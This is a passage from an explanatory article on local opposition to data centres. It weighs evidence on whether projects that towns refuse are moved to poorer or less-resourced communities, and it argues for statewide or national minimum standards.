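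Not all communities get to vote. ABC News reports that residents of the places that voted in November were on average more than 83% white and less than 5% Black. It also cites research finding that majority-Black communities are more than twice as likely to host a data centre as majority-white ones. Some of that gap may arise because data centres have clustered in and around cities, but the gap still means that many people who live near data centres didn't get the chance to refuse one.

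### Where refused projects go

If a town with good lawyers rejects a project, the company may build it in a town with less legal help. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, quoted in CleanTechnica's *We May Be Looking At The Debate About AI & Data Centers*, predicts that the next community will be "probably a poorer and more desperate one". The history of the hazardous-waste industry makes this plausible. James Hamilton's *Testing for Environmental Racism* (1995) found that companies in that industry tended to plan expansions where residents were less likely to vote, which is a rough sign of how hard they would fight.

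For data centres, the evidence so far is suggestive at best. Tilton (2026) found in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that only a quarter of nearly 700 local restrictions and proposals were in rural areas, although companies plan to build two-thirds of new facilities there. This fits the prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that AI campuses need a lot of land. And only about one in seven Americans lives in a rural area, so the rural share of restrictions and proposals is larger than the rural share of the population.

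The most direct evidence comes from Miklian, who compared projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with other projects. Construction had started on 16% of the first group and 47% of the second. But most projects in the first group were announced in 2026, which left little time for construction to start. After adjusting for the month of announcement and the project's size, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Of the 24 cancelled projects in the restricted counties, ten appear to have been cancelled before the restriction passed. Miklian says longer follow-up is needed to distinguish projects that companies abandoned from those they moved.

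Moving a project isn't always bad. Louisiana Energy Services eventually built its enrichment plant near Eunice, New Mexico, where local leaders wanted it. A gas plant in open country may kill fewer people than the same plant in a suburb. But the new hosts may benefit less. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers benefit better-off cities and towns more than rural areas*, argue that places with strong economies gain the most from data centres.

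A town that refuses a plant isn't to blame if the company then chooses a site where it can pollute more cheaply. But the risk of that happening is a good reason to set basic limits for a whole state or country. If every site had to have catalysts and quiet fans, a company could still look for a willing host, but it couldn't save money by finding one too weak to insist on them. New York's pause isn't enough on its own, because a developer who doesn't want to wait can build in Pennsylvania.
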